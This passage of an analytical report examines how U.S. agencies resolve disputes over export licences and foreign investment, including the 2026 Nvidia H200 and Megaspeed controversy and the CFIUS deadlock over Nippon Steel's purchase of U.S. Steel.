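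It may also have dropped them because it expected to lose an appeal. Between February 1997 and February 1999, departments appealed 70 cases to the Advisory Committee and got the chair's decision overturned in six. The inspectors took the fall in appeals during the 1990s as a sign that the system was working well, but officials who expect to lose will also stop appealing. An appeal that fails to stop an export can still change its conditions. In both of the sampled cases that Defense appealed, the Advisory Committee approved the export unanimously but revised the conditions.

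The chair ruled against a majority of the departments in only about 5 per cent of cases, and the majority appealed almost every time. There were some 1,550 cases in fiscal years 1997 and 1998, so the chair would have made nearly 80 such rulings, roughly the number of appeals. Most appeals therefore probably came from a majority that had lost. If so, senior officials usually let these rulings stand even though most of their own staff had opposed them, perhaps after changing the conditions.

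A chair with this much power needs to be independent of Commerce. Officials at the Justice Department and the National Security Agency, which both took part in decisions on encryption exports in the late 1990s, had doubts about the chair's independence. The chair had told them that a ruling beginning "The Chair determines" was the chair's own, but that one in the passive voice, such as "It has been decided", could mean that Commerce managers had dictated it. The inspectors reviewed six rulings that the National Security Agency found suspicious, and all six were in the active voice.

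Every department except Commerce had accepted Justice's conditions, which kept Chile and the Czech Republic off the list of destinations. Commerce wanted both countries included, and the licence included them. Nobody appealed. Commerce managers told the inspectors that they had explained policy to the chair but had never dictated a vote. The chair confirmed the code but said such instructions were rare. The same chair had recently approved another licence over the objections of every department, including Commerce.

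Exporters could also bypass the interagency escalation process. A company refused a licence could appeal to Commerce's Under Secretary, whose decision was final and who had no duty to consult anyone. Defense officials doubted that this procedure was still lawful and stopped taking part in it. Commerce resolved 22 licence appeals between October 1997 and December 1998 and approved three. Two of the three were for exports to India that Defense still wanted to refuse. The Under Secretary did consult the other departments, and most supported approval, so these cases are better evidence of a gap in the rules than of its abuse.

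### Does Commerce override Defense today?

A failed amendment in 2021 would have changed how the Operating Committee decides. It came up while the House of Representatives was considering the annual defence bill and a foreign policy bill called the EAGLE Act. According to Kim, the amendment would have let a single department's view dominate. An objection from Defense might then have been enough to stop an export.

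Kim wrote the article partly to argue against this. Kim writes that in recent years the great majority of the chair's rulings matched a unanimous recommendation from the departments, and that the chair went against Defense only when the facts did not support Defense's position or the regulations gave no ground for refusal. In Kim's view, a department that thinks the regulations are too loose should get them changed rather than ask the chair to ignore them in a particular case.

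This is a good argument for having a neutral official apply the rules, but weak evidence that the official was right. Kim made most of the rulings, and the discussions are confidential, so nobody outside government can check how often Defense objected or how good its reasons were. The 1998 sample, in which Defense opposed most of the approvals, also suggests that unanimity has not always been the norm.

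In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023), the committee's Republican chairman, Michael McCaul, accused the Bureau of routinely ignoring "key input" from the security and foreign policy agencies, and of approving almost every licence for controlled technology going to China. He thought part of the problem was that the Bureau sits within Commerce, which also promotes exports.

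The Bureau approved 85 per cent of applications in fiscal year 2023, returned 13 per cent without a decision and refused 2 per cent. The high approval rate does not prove that anyone was overruled, because most approvals involved no dispute and exporters tend not to apply when they expect a refusal.

Commerce's inspectors later reviewed 76 of the 17,801 applications for exports to China that the Bureau had approved over five years to September 2022, and found none that broke the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. If the 76 were a random sample, up to about 4 per cent of the approvals, or some 700 licences, could still have broken the rules. The review also does not settle McCaul's complaint, which was largely that the rules themselves allowed too much.

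A change in the administration's policy seems to matter more than the voting rules. According to the Bureau's 2025 report, the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences for exports to companies on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that generally cannot receive American exports without one. Most of these licences were for SMIC and Huawei. In the last nine months of 2025, the Bureau granted 16. The report was written to flatter the new administration and does not include the number of companies that applied. Still, the drop is very large, and the same departments were voting under the same process for escalating disputes.

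### When agreed conditions disappear

Departments often drop an objection in return for conditions on the licence, so it matters whether those conditions end up on it. Defense officials gave GAO a list of seven licences from which the Bureau had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed. The Bureau had not told the officials, who found out when they looked up old licences as precedents for new applications. The buyers were in China, India, Singapore, Ukraine and elsewhere.

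The Bureau acknowledged removing conditions from five of the seven licences and said it had ultimately imposed conditions on the other two. It said that in three of the five cases the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made, and in the remaining two they covered goods or uses unrelated to the application. The Bureau relied on a memorandum about standard licence terms that it had sent to the other departments in 2014. Defense officials answered that the leaders of both departments had agreed the memorandum did not let the Bureau remove conditions without asking.

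If the Bureau's description is accurate, the lost conditions would have added little protection. But GAO does not reproduce them, and the officials who wrote them never had the chance to argue that they mattered. The seven licences also do not show how common the practice was, because Defense chose them and GAO did not check a sample of others.

The Bureau told GAO that in 2023 it had agreed to stop removing such conditions and to escalate disagreements instead. GAO doubted that this would be enough, because the seven cases had already been escalated when the Bureau removed the conditions. It recommended that Commerce consult the other departments before changing any condition those departments had proposed, and agree new written guidance with them. Commerce accepted both recommendations.

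The inspectors had already found in 1999 that licensing officers were adding, rewording and dropping conditions after the Operating Committee had decided. In one case the Bureau issued a licence for an export to China without conditions that Defense had been promised. This came to light only when the exporter applied to send something else to the same project. Defense refused to approve the second licence until the Bureau had corrected the first. The Bureau's lawyers agreed that licensing officers had no authority to alter the committee's conditions. An internal task force had already proposed giving the committee the staff to process these licences itself. Managers rejected even a final signature by the chair, saying the committee lacked the resources.

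### The same departments under other rules

Some related decisions do give a single department a veto. The four departments also manage the Entity List, with the Treasury joining them where appropriate. They can add a company by majority vote but need a unanimous vote to remove one, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. The other departments can therefore add a company over Commerce's objection, and Defense alone can then keep it on the list indefinitely. Scharpf's trap applies only to removals. The list had more than 2,650 entries by September 2023, after the departments had added 465 that year.

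Exports of civil nuclear technology follow a different rule, Part 810 of the Energy Department's regulations, which requires American companies to get permission to share reactor or fuel technology with foreigners. A general authorisation covers many friendly countries. In other cases the Secretary of Energy decides, but the Atomic Energy Act requires the State Department to agree. The Energy Department must also consult Commerce, Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but does not need their agreement.

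State therefore has a formal veto that no committee chair can overrule. If the machine tool were a reactor design, State could stop the sale by withholding its consent, whereas under Commerce's rules it would have to object in time. Defense would have less power than it does over an ordinary export, because it could give its opinion but could not take the case to a committee. Giving State a veto makes some sense here, since the main danger is that a foreign government will misuse the technology, but it also leaves no formal way to settle a dispute between State and Energy below the White House.

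### Why decisions have slowed down

The Bureau took an average of 37 days to process an application in fiscal year 2022 and 38 days in 2023. The average rose to 60 days in calendar year 2024 and 62 days in 2025, even though the number of applications had fallen to about 30,500. The Bureau stresses that 62 days is well below the 90-day benchmark, but with an average that high, many applications could still have taken longer than 90 days.

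Formal disputes can explain little of this delay. They affected 1.6 per cent of applications in 2023, so even if every disputed case had taken an extra year, the overall average would have risen by only six days. The delay must come mostly from applications that never reached the Operating Committee, though slower reviews by the other departments may have contributed.

Work stoppages at the Bureau partly explain the slowdown in 2025, but not the one in 2024. Soon after the Trump administration took office, licensing officers were ordered to suspend all processing, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The suspension lasted for months. Late in the year, the federal government shut down for 43 days.

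Members of both parties have since backed a bill that would require the Bureau to decide within 90 days, report more to Congress and undergo an audit (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*). The existing regulation already sets much the same deadline, so the reporting and the audit would probably make more difference.

A deadline would also not affect decisions made outside the ladder. The Bureau can tell a single company that a particular product now needs a licence by sending what officials call an "is-informed" letter. A draft amendment of June 2026, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would require the Bureau to put these licences through the same review by other departments as the rest. Its sponsor presumably thought the Bureau was not always doing so.

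In early 2025, a former senior export control official made a more serious accusation in letters to the Senate Banking Committee. In one letter, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025), the writer alleged that officials were printing out applications on which all the departments had already agreed and handing them to Commerce's acting Under Secretary to "personally decide the outcome". The writer called this a direct violation of the 2018 Act. These cases would not appear in the dispute statistics, because the departments had not disagreed.

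## What happens when the lead department does not carry out a joint decision?

Rules about votes and appeals depend on an official to write up, sign and publish what the agencies or the President decide. In export control, that official usually works for the Commerce Department. Commerce may therefore be able to stop a new restriction without winning the argument against it, by not issuing it. This seems to have happened in a 2026 dispute over Nvidia's AI chips and China, although much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials.

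### Chips for a share of the sales

Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, designed the H20 to be weak enough to sell in China under earlier export controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company that it needed a licence for the H20 too. In August the administration agreed to grant licences, and Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales.

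The H200 is more powerful, though a generation behind Nvidia's main chips. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, President Trump approved its sale to China in December 2025 after intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the government's share rose to 25 per cent. In *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios, Caputo and Curi (2026) call the 25 per cent a tariff. The label could matter in court because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The payment does not make an export safer, though an ordinary licence condition might, and it gives the government a financial reason to approve.

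The President's decision set the policy, but Nvidia still needed licences, so State, Defense and Energy could review the applications and escalate disputes through the usual committees. In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections.

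That would not necessarily break the rules. The Operating Committee's chair can overrule the other departments, but they can then appeal. If Kessler bypassed the committee, the other departments lost their chance to appeal. Whether these cases went to the committee therefore matters more than how fast Kessler wanted them decided.

The hurry may have made little practical difference. The Chinese government held back its own approvals, H200 chips piled up in Hong Kong, and Nvidia told investors on 17 November that it had stopped selling licensed chips from the H200 family to China.

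### Three approvals and no action

Commerce was reportedly much slower to restrict exports. American officials suspected Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, of passing Nvidia chips to China. An obvious response was to put Megaspeed on the Entity List of restricted foreign organisations.

Caputo and Curi report that Trump approved action in May, in August and on 5 November against suspected diversion of Nvidia chips, but Commerce did not act. Their account relies on six senior sources, some of whom heard the discussions while others knew of them only from briefings. They also report that at one meeting after a classified warning circulated in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, pressed Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to impose restrictions. One source said Kessler and Lutnick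 refused.

The account of 5 November is the most detailed. Bessent asked Lutnick in the White House Situation Room why Commerce had not imposed the controls, especially on Megaspeed. Hegseth sided with Bessent, as did Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Marco Rubio, who was both Secretary of State and national security adviser. Lutnick seemed to agree, but then muttered that he needed to check with the President. Someone proposed asking him that day, and the group went to the Oval Office. Lutnick warned Trump that the restrictions would start a trade war with China. The others replied that China was already doing the things Lutnick feared. Trump told them to go ahead. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back". Commerce had still not acted six days later, when Axios published the report.

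A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick but did not immediately comment on the other allegations, including those about the three approvals.

Lutnick's reported fear of a trade war had some basis. In September 2025 the Bureau had extended the Entity List's restrictions to many companies owned by those on the list. It suspended the new rule that November, as part of a truce in which China also suspended some of its controls on rare earths. The suspension was about to expire when the Oval Office meeting took place. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Commerce therefore held back this rule openly, in a published document with an end date, but published no such document about its failure to list Megaspeed.

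### How inaction becomes a veto

Formally, Commerce cannot keep a company off the Entity List by itself, because the committee that manages the list adds companies by majority vote. But this rule had not been enough to get Megaspeed listed. Bessent said on television on 13 November that the Treasury, Defense, State and the Trade Representative had favoured listing the company for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

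At most three of Bessent's four agencies could vote on the committee. The Trade Representative has no seat, and the Treasury does not join every case. If the Treasury took part, it could form a majority with State and Defense, with three votes out of five. Otherwise State and Defense had two votes out of four and would have needed Energy, which Bessent did not mention. The export regulations require a vote within 30 days, but that period starts only when the committee's chair, who comes from Commerce, circulates a proposal.

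After a vote to list a company, officials in the Bureau still have to draft an entry with the company's names and addresses, state the legal grounds, get the text signed and send it to the Federal Register, the government's official journal. If they stop at any step, the company is not listed and foreign trade with it continues as before. They do not have to vote against the listing or explain themselves in writing, and the other departments have no ruling to appeal. It is much harder for Defense to stop an export, because it must object in time and give legal reasons.

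The machine-tool example from the section on theory shows when a lead department would want to stall. There is no control yet, so the current rule is 0, and Commerce would like it to be 2. Suppose the President sides with Defense and orders a rule of 6. Commerce's preferred rule is two points from the current one and four from the President's, so Commerce would rather leave the draft unfinished. If the President had ordered 3, Commerce would publish it. Commerce will issue any rule below 4 without prompting and has a reason to stall any rule above 4, which was also the highest rule it would accept when it had a formal veto. An appeal to the President is supposed to overcome that veto, but Commerce can regain it by not acting, for as long as the President doesn't follow up.

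A department gains from stalling only if it prefers the default outcome. Nvidia could not ship an H200 to China without a licence, so officials who wanted the sales had to act, and Kessler reportedly hurried them along. Suppliers could generally deal with Megaspeed until Commerce listed it, so officials who opposed a listing only had to wait. The reports describe haste in the first case and delay in the second, but the result favoured exports in both.

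A department that stalls also takes risks, because the President may notice, frustrated colleagues may talk to reporters, and Congress may demand documents. Innocent delay is common, since a listing needs evidence and careful drafting. An outsider who sees only that nothing has happened cannot easily tell whether the department is stalling.

### The Treasury takes over the drafting

On 15 November, ten days after the Oval Office meeting, Commerce released a new rule on AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's security staff. This is an odd way for a department to describe its own regulation. Commerce officials may have been giving credit, or they may have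 wanted exporters to blame the Treasury and the Council for the rule.

The rule addresses a gap in the existing controls that could let a Chinese company rent time on an advanced chip in a data centre abroad even if it could not buy one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned users. It took effect on 19 November. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal.

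If the lead department is reluctant, another department can draft the rule, as the Treasury did here. Commerce still had to issue the rule, but it is harder to stall over a finished text than over an instruction to act, because only publication remains. The disadvantage is that the drafting moves away from Commerce, which knows the exporters best. Morrison Foerster's lawyers write that some of the changes were unexpected and will have major effects on a broad set of industries. A department with less experience of export licensing is more likely to miss such effects, though the lawyers' comments do not show that the Treasury drafted badly.

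Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the rule covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, three of them with Megaspeed in their names. They now need a licence for anything under the main American export regulations, and officials will presume that applications should be refused. The stated ground is a "significant risk" of diversion, with no claim that any diversion took place. The rule attributes the decision to the interagency committee.

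If Trump did approve action against Megaspeed in May, Commerce held it up for about six months. Commerce listed the company 18 days after the Oval Office meeting and 10 days after Bessent's interview. Publicity probably did more than the committee's procedure to end the delay.

### How far to trust the account

The delay is well established. Bessent described it on the record. He was a party to the quarrel, but Trump also said of Lutnick on 16 November that "He might have delayed it", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Neither remark confirms that Trump had approved action three times.

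That claim rests on Axios's unnamed sources. Six sources are better than one, but those who relied on briefings may have been repeating one person's account. Most of the officials Caputo and Curi quote also sound like opponents of Lutnick's position. Such sources can reliably report that a meeting took place and roughly who argued for what. They are less reliable on exact words, and they cannot know what Lutnick and Trump said to each other alone.

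Lutnick's private conversations with Trump may matter most. One official complained that Lutnick had previously met Trump privately to change his mind. If Lutnick succeeded, even for a few weeks, Commerce was following the President's latest instructions, and the other officials were angry about a reversal made in a meeting they did not attend. What Trump approved also matters, because "action" might mean listing Megaspeed, writing a broader rule, or preparing proposals for either.

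Accounts of what the President knew in May also conflict. Caputo and Curi report that the classified warning about Huang's relationship reached him that month. Public Trust Tracker records that on 9 November a reporter asked Trump whether he had known of the relationship when he was on a trip to China in May. Trump answered, "No, I didn't hear about it then." Perhaps the warning reached the President's office but not the President; otherwise, either Trump or the sources are wrong.

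In a joint statement of 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) write that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's premises in June with the Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments did not give this investigation as a reason for the delay. It could explain why Commerce waited, since prosecutors sometimes want other agencies to hold back so as not to alert a suspect. But Megaspeed already knew about the inquiry, because the inspectors had interviewed its chief executive. Commerce also listed the company only a week after the two departments had described the criminal case as continuing.

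The statement suggests that the delay did less damage than critics fear. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, 11 months before Trump's first reported approval. A listing would still have mattered because it also binds resellers and other suppliers.

Lutnick's motives are harder still to establish. CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* reports that critics are asking whether a friendship with Huang and ties to Chinese companies weakened Commerce's oversight. Lutnick used to run the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, which held about $1.2 billion of Nvidia stock when Trump chose Lutnick for the job. These are good reasons to ask the question, but a sincere fear of a trade war would have produced the same delay. (A later section discusses how to test for hidden trade motives.)

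Congress may learn more from Lutnick's public testimony, which he has agreed to give on 17 December (Faisal, 2026, *Lutnick Agrees to Public Testimony on Nvidia Chips*). He had agreed to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December but backed out. *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, threatened to compel the testimony and ordered Commerce to preserve its documents. EconoTimes' *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Agrees to Testify Over Nvidia’s China-Related Chips* (2026) cites three people who said the White House had first told Lutnick not to attend. If they are right, Lutnick was not acting alone in December, and may not have been in May. Dated drafts of the listing, or a written instruction from the President, would be better evidence of whether he acted alone in May than anyone's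 memory of the meetings.

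## What happened when CFIUS could not agree on Nippon Steel?

In the Megaspeed dispute, the President reportedly sided with most of the agencies, but one department held up the result. When CFIUS reviewed Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel in 2024, a minority of its members may have been enough to give President Biden the decision he wanted. Biden blocked the sale in January 2025. Five months later President Trump, who had also promised to block it, approved it on terms that give the government lasting power over the company.

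### A takeover in an election year

By 2023 U.S. Steel, founded in 1901, was only the third-largest American steelmaker. Several companies made unsolicited offers for it that year. One of them, Cleveland-Cliffs, had a written promise from the United Steelworkers union to support no other bidder. U.S. Steel's board instead chose Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, which offered $55 a share in cash, or about $14.1 billion, and the companies announced the sale in December. These details come from the two companies' lawsuit against the government, *Petition for Review* (2025), which gives one side's account but contains dates and public quotations that are easy to check.

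Politicians of both parties objected quickly. That December, Senator Hawley's office (2023) released a letter arguing that foreign companies should not be able to buy American ones and then benefit from trade protections Congress meant for American industry. Trump said in January 2024 that he would block the sale if he returned to office. U.S. Steel has its headquarters in Pittsburgh, and both parties badly wanted to win Pennsylvania in that year's presidential election.

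The companies sent CFIUS their notice on 11 March 2024. On 14 March Biden said it was "vital" for U.S. Steel to stay American-owned, without mentioning national security. The union endorsed him six days later. CFIUS accepted the notice on 26 March, so Biden had taken his position before the review period began.

### Three rounds of review

The companies withdrew and refiled their notice twice, so the committee's 90-day period ran three times, until 23 December. They first offered written commitments in the summer. CFIUS first set out its concerns on 31 August, the Saturday of a holiday weekend, in a 17-page letter that asked for an answer within one business day. The companies replied with 100 pages. According to U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel, the committee's staff said in October that political appointees had not authorised them even to comment on the companies' draft mitigation agreement.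 The committee never sent a draft of its own.

Opponents of the sale disagreed. An official familiar with their views told The Washington Post that Nippon Steel had had a year to produce a meaningful plan and had repeatedly failed (reprinted in Stars and Stripes, 2025). Judging which account is fairer would require the committee's own papers.

On 23 December the committee told the companies that it could not agree on whether their proposals were enough, and the case went to the President. A week later the companies offered their largest concession, a ten-year ban on reducing capacity at most of U.S. Steel's mills without the committee's approval. On 2 January Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and other aides raised the option of a conditional block, which would have let Nippon Steel keep making proposals and in effect left the decision to Trump. Biden blocked the sale outright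 the next day.

### Which agencies opposed the sale?

Nearly all the evidence about the members' positions comes from unnamed officials.

| Member | Reported view in late 2024 |
|---|---|
| Treasury, State, Defense | Conditions could handle any risk |
| Justice | Did not share the opponents' objections; warned that a block could bring a lawsuit |
| Trade Representative | Against the sale |
| Energy | Against the sale, or leaning that way |
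| Commerce | Unclear; accounts conflict |
| Homeland Security, White House science office | No reported view |

The most precise account is Bloomberg's *Biden Decision on US Steel Deal Followed Divide in His Orbit* (2025), which puts State, Defense and the Treasury on one side, and the Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, and the Energy Department on the other. Commerce had written much of the risk analysis, but its secretary, Gina Raimondo, left the department's position ambiguous. That may explain why one source told CNN (2025) that Commerce officials had concerns about the sale, while the Post heard that top Commerce officials had doubts about blocking it. *Nippon Steel's Bid for U.S. Steel Blocked under National Security Law* (2025), from the law firm Freshfields, states that Tai reportedly led the push for a block and that Defense did not support it. Freshfields was relaying press reports,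 and the same few officials may have spoken to several reporters, so the agreement between these accounts is weaker evidence than it looks.

The accounts differ on whether all the committee's members saw a risk. *Biden will decide whether US Steel can be sold* (Boak, Levy and Khalil, 2024), an Associated Press report, quotes an official who said that some agencies doubted the sale would create a risk. Bloomberg's sources said that the members agreed there was a risk and disagreed only about whether conditions could deal with it. The committee's letter of 23 December, as the companies describe it, fits Bloomberg's version better.

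Biden (2025) wrote in *Statement on the President's Order Regarding the Proposed Acquisition* that a committee of experts had "determined" that the sale would create risk. That was accurate if Bloomberg's sources are right, but it left out that the Defense Department thought conditions could deal with the risk. If the Associated Press's official is right, the committee had not made that determination.

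### Was steel supply a real security concern?

The best argument for blocking the deal rests on Nippon Steel's commercial incentives, and it holds even if the United States trusts Japan. The world has more steelmaking capacity than it needs, so when demand falls, a global producer has to choose which mills to close. In its letter of 14 December, CFIUS warned that Nippon Steel's incentives differed from U.S. Steel's and that it might cut American capacity for reasons that arose outside the United States. Some officials also feared that the Japanese government would press the company to protect mills and jobs at home. If American capacity fell, the United States might lack steel for transport, construction and energy, and it could not quickly reopen closed mills in a war.

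This concern predates Nippon Steel's bid. The Commerce Department published a report on steel imports and national security in 2018. Britain's government has since gone further and nationalized British Steel, according to ABC News' *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity* (2026), although a Chinese owner raises worries that a Japanese one does not.

Opponents also had specific reasons to doubt the conditions on offer. Linklaters' *Biden Blocks Nippon Steel-US Steel* (2025) points out that a ten-year promise does little to address worries about the industry's long-term survival. The promise covered the capacity to make steel, so output could still fall with demand, according to a Washington Post report in the Daily Herald. Bloomberg reports that one clause might have released Nippon Steel from its promised investments if there was a strike. The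 union's president, David McCall, said the company could pick a fight with the union and use the clause to cancel the investments.

However, U.S. Steel sold nothing to the armed forces, and CFIUS acknowledged that the government did not directly buy the kind of steel it made. Blocking the sale also did nothing to keep the mills open. U.S. Steel's managers had warned that they might close some without Nippon Steel's money, and the government had no power to stop them under American ownership. The proposed agreement would have given the government that power. The supply argument therefore supports strict conditions much better than a block, unless a block would have brought a better buyer. The obvious candidate was Cleveland-Cliffs, which the companies said would then have controlled all American iron ore reserves.

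### How unusual was the block?

U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel count eight earlier cases in which a President used this power. The table adds theirs.

| Year | President | American business | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | George H. W. Bush | MAMCO, aircraft parts | Chinese state aerospace company |
| 2012 | Obama | Wind farms near military airspace | Ralls, Chinese-owned |
| 2016 | Obama | US arm of Aixtron, chipmaking equipment | Chinese-backed fund |
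| 2017 | Trump | Lattice Semiconductor, chips | Chinese-backed fund |
| 2018 | Trump | Qualcomm, chips | Broadcom, then based in Singapore |
| 2020 | Trump | StayNTouch, hotel software | Beijing Shiji, Chinese |
| 2020 | Trump | Musical.ly, a video app | ByteDance, Chinese |
| 2024 | Biden | Land near a missile base | MineOne, Chinese-backed |
| 2025 | Biden | U.S. Steel | Nippon Steel, Japanese |

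A President had blocked a non-Chinese investment before, in the Broadcom case, though the worry there was still about China. Freshfields' lawyers overlook that case when they write that no President had done so. The earlier cases nearly all involved military sites, sensitive technology or Americans' personal data, and steel for cars fits none of these categories. Japanese investors filed 56 notices with CFIUS from 2021 to 2023, and none led to a block.

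According to Freshfields, agencies with security expertise had asked for every earlier block. CFIUS members may have argued privately over some of those cases too, but in the Nippon Steel case the split became public, and the Defense Department was reportedly on the losing side of an argument about national security. Michael Leiter, a lawyer who handles CFIUS cases, told CNN that the case was an "outlier" and would set little precedent.

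### Trump reopens the case

U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel sued on 6 January 2025. Courts cannot review the President's decision, but they can examine the process behind it. In 2014, according to the law firm MassPoint, a federal appeals court ruled that the government had to show the Chinese-owned company Ralls the unclassified evidence for blocking its wind farms and let it reply. The two steel companies argued that Biden had decided their case before there was any evidence to reply to.

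The companies got no ruling on this before the sale went through. CFIUS first extended their deadline for abandoning the deal to 18 June (TRT World, *Biden admin delays enforcing order blocking Nippon Steel, US Steel deal*, 2025). On 7 April, Trump gave the committee 45 days to review the sale from scratch and to state each agency's position and reasons (White House, *Review of Proposed United States Steel Corporation Acquisition*). No President had reopened a closed review before, according to *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025).

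The committee reported on 21 May and was divided again. A White House official told Reuters that most of the agencies thought conditions could probably address any risks (Troy, 2025, *National security panel split on risks of U.S. Steel deal*). Trump approved the sale on 13 June, and the appeals court put the lawsuit on hold the same day (MLex, 2025, *DC Circuit Court grants US DOJ motion*). The sale closed on 18 June.

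Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* (2025), keeps Biden's prohibition but lifts it if the companies sign and obey an agreement with the government. This is close to the conditional block that Biden's advisers had discussed. The order also repeats Biden's finding that Nippon Steel might threaten national security. Trump needed that finding because, without a threat to national security, he would have had no power under this law to impose conditions.

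### Did the deadlock decide the outcome?

The deadlock sent the case to Biden, who had already announced his view of the sale. S&P Global's *Experts warn Biden's blocking of US Steel-Nippon Deal potentially damaging* (2025) points out that he could block it only because CFIUS had failed to agree. In Bloomberg's account, opposition from Tai's office and the Energy Department gave him what he needed to do so.

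But Biden's announcement may also have caused the deadlock. Everyone knew that he wanted to block the sale, so the prospect of a presidential decision did not push Tai to compromise. Even very strict conditions would have given her less than refusing to agree. State, Defense and the Treasury had no comparable threat. If the petition is right that the staff did not negotiate with the companies, this would also explain why.

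The companies go further and suggest that Tai objected at the White House's request. Their evidence is mostly timing and public appearances with the union and Cleveland-Cliffs. Tai was already campaigning for a "worker-centered" trade policy and may have objected without being asked.

It is also unclear whether Biden acted to win votes. He made his decision two months after the election and long after he had left the race. Linklaters' lawyers think this timing partly undercuts the electoral explanation. One official told the Post that the argument "came down to politics and legacy", and another thought Biden was following his heart. Neither motive is the security finding that the law requires, but a President can want to please a union and also believe that steel supply is a security matter.

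Trump's reversal shows that a president's announced view does not always determine the result. He vowed in December 2024 to block the sale, and he still publicly opposed a foreign takeover during the second review. The divided report then left him free to decide either way. In both rounds, escalation replaced the agencies' judgement with the President's.

### Would a majority have cleared the sale?

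Nine members had a vote, so five would have been a majority. Three reportedly favoured conditions, and Linklaters' lawyers say the Justice Department also had no strong objections. With those four, one more vote from Commerce, Homeland Security or the White House science office would have made a majority. U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel believe about two-thirds of the members accepted their terms. David Plotinsky, who used to run the Justice Department's office for CFIUS cases, also concluded from press reports that most members wanted to clear the sale.

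CFIUS therefore probably had a majority in December 2024, though nobody has published a count. The majority in May 2025 does not prove this, because by then Trump's appointees had replaced Biden's and Nippon Steel had raised its investment pledge from $2.7 billion to $14 billion.

Even with five votes, a majority rule might not have saved the sale. Commerce helped lead this review, so it would have had to certify that no security concerns remained, and its secretary, Raimondo, had avoided taking a side. The President can also dismiss the committee's members at will. Some may have felt free to favour conditions because their votes could not clear the sale. If five votes had been enough, Biden would have had a strong reason to call the waverers, and they would have had to defy him openly to clear the sale.

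A majority rule would have helped more if Biden had not cared about the case, because it would have kept two reluctant agencies from sending it to the White House by themselves.

### Security conditions or industrial policy?

Under the agreement, U.S. Steel issued the government a "golden share", which pays nothing but carries a veto over many decisions. *Following de novo CFIUS review, U.S. government approves Nippon Steel's proposed acquisition* (Joseloff, 2025) lists the terms that Commerce Secretary Lutnick made public. The company needs the President's consent to change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, reduce or delay promised investments, send production or jobs abroad, or close plants before certain dates. Other terms cover salaries, raw materials and acquisitions. The government reportedly also appoints one of three independent directors and can reject the other two.

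Ordinary mitigation agreements also sometimes give the government a say over plant closures, so Joseloff thinks the share is new mainly in the range of decisions it covers. Lawyers at O'Melveny describe the use of commitments unrelated to national security as a major shift for CFIUS.

Only some of the terms look like industrial policy. Those on plants, production and investment address the risk that CFIUS had identified, because they make it harder for Nippon Steel to shrink American steelmaking. The terms on U.S. Steel's name and headquarters have no obvious connection with steel supply. However, the companies had offered to keep both long before Trump took office, and Nippon Steel's Eiji Hashimoto said that the golden share was his company's idea, according to Fortune (2025), so the government got industrial policy partly because a buyer that needed approval was willing to offer it.

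The government first used the share within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel told 800 workers at its mill in Granite City, Illinois, that production would stop in November, though it would keep paying them. Trump used the share to halt the plan (Fortune, 2025). The veto therefore protected production more than wages, which fits the supply argument, but it also spared the administration an awkward closure.

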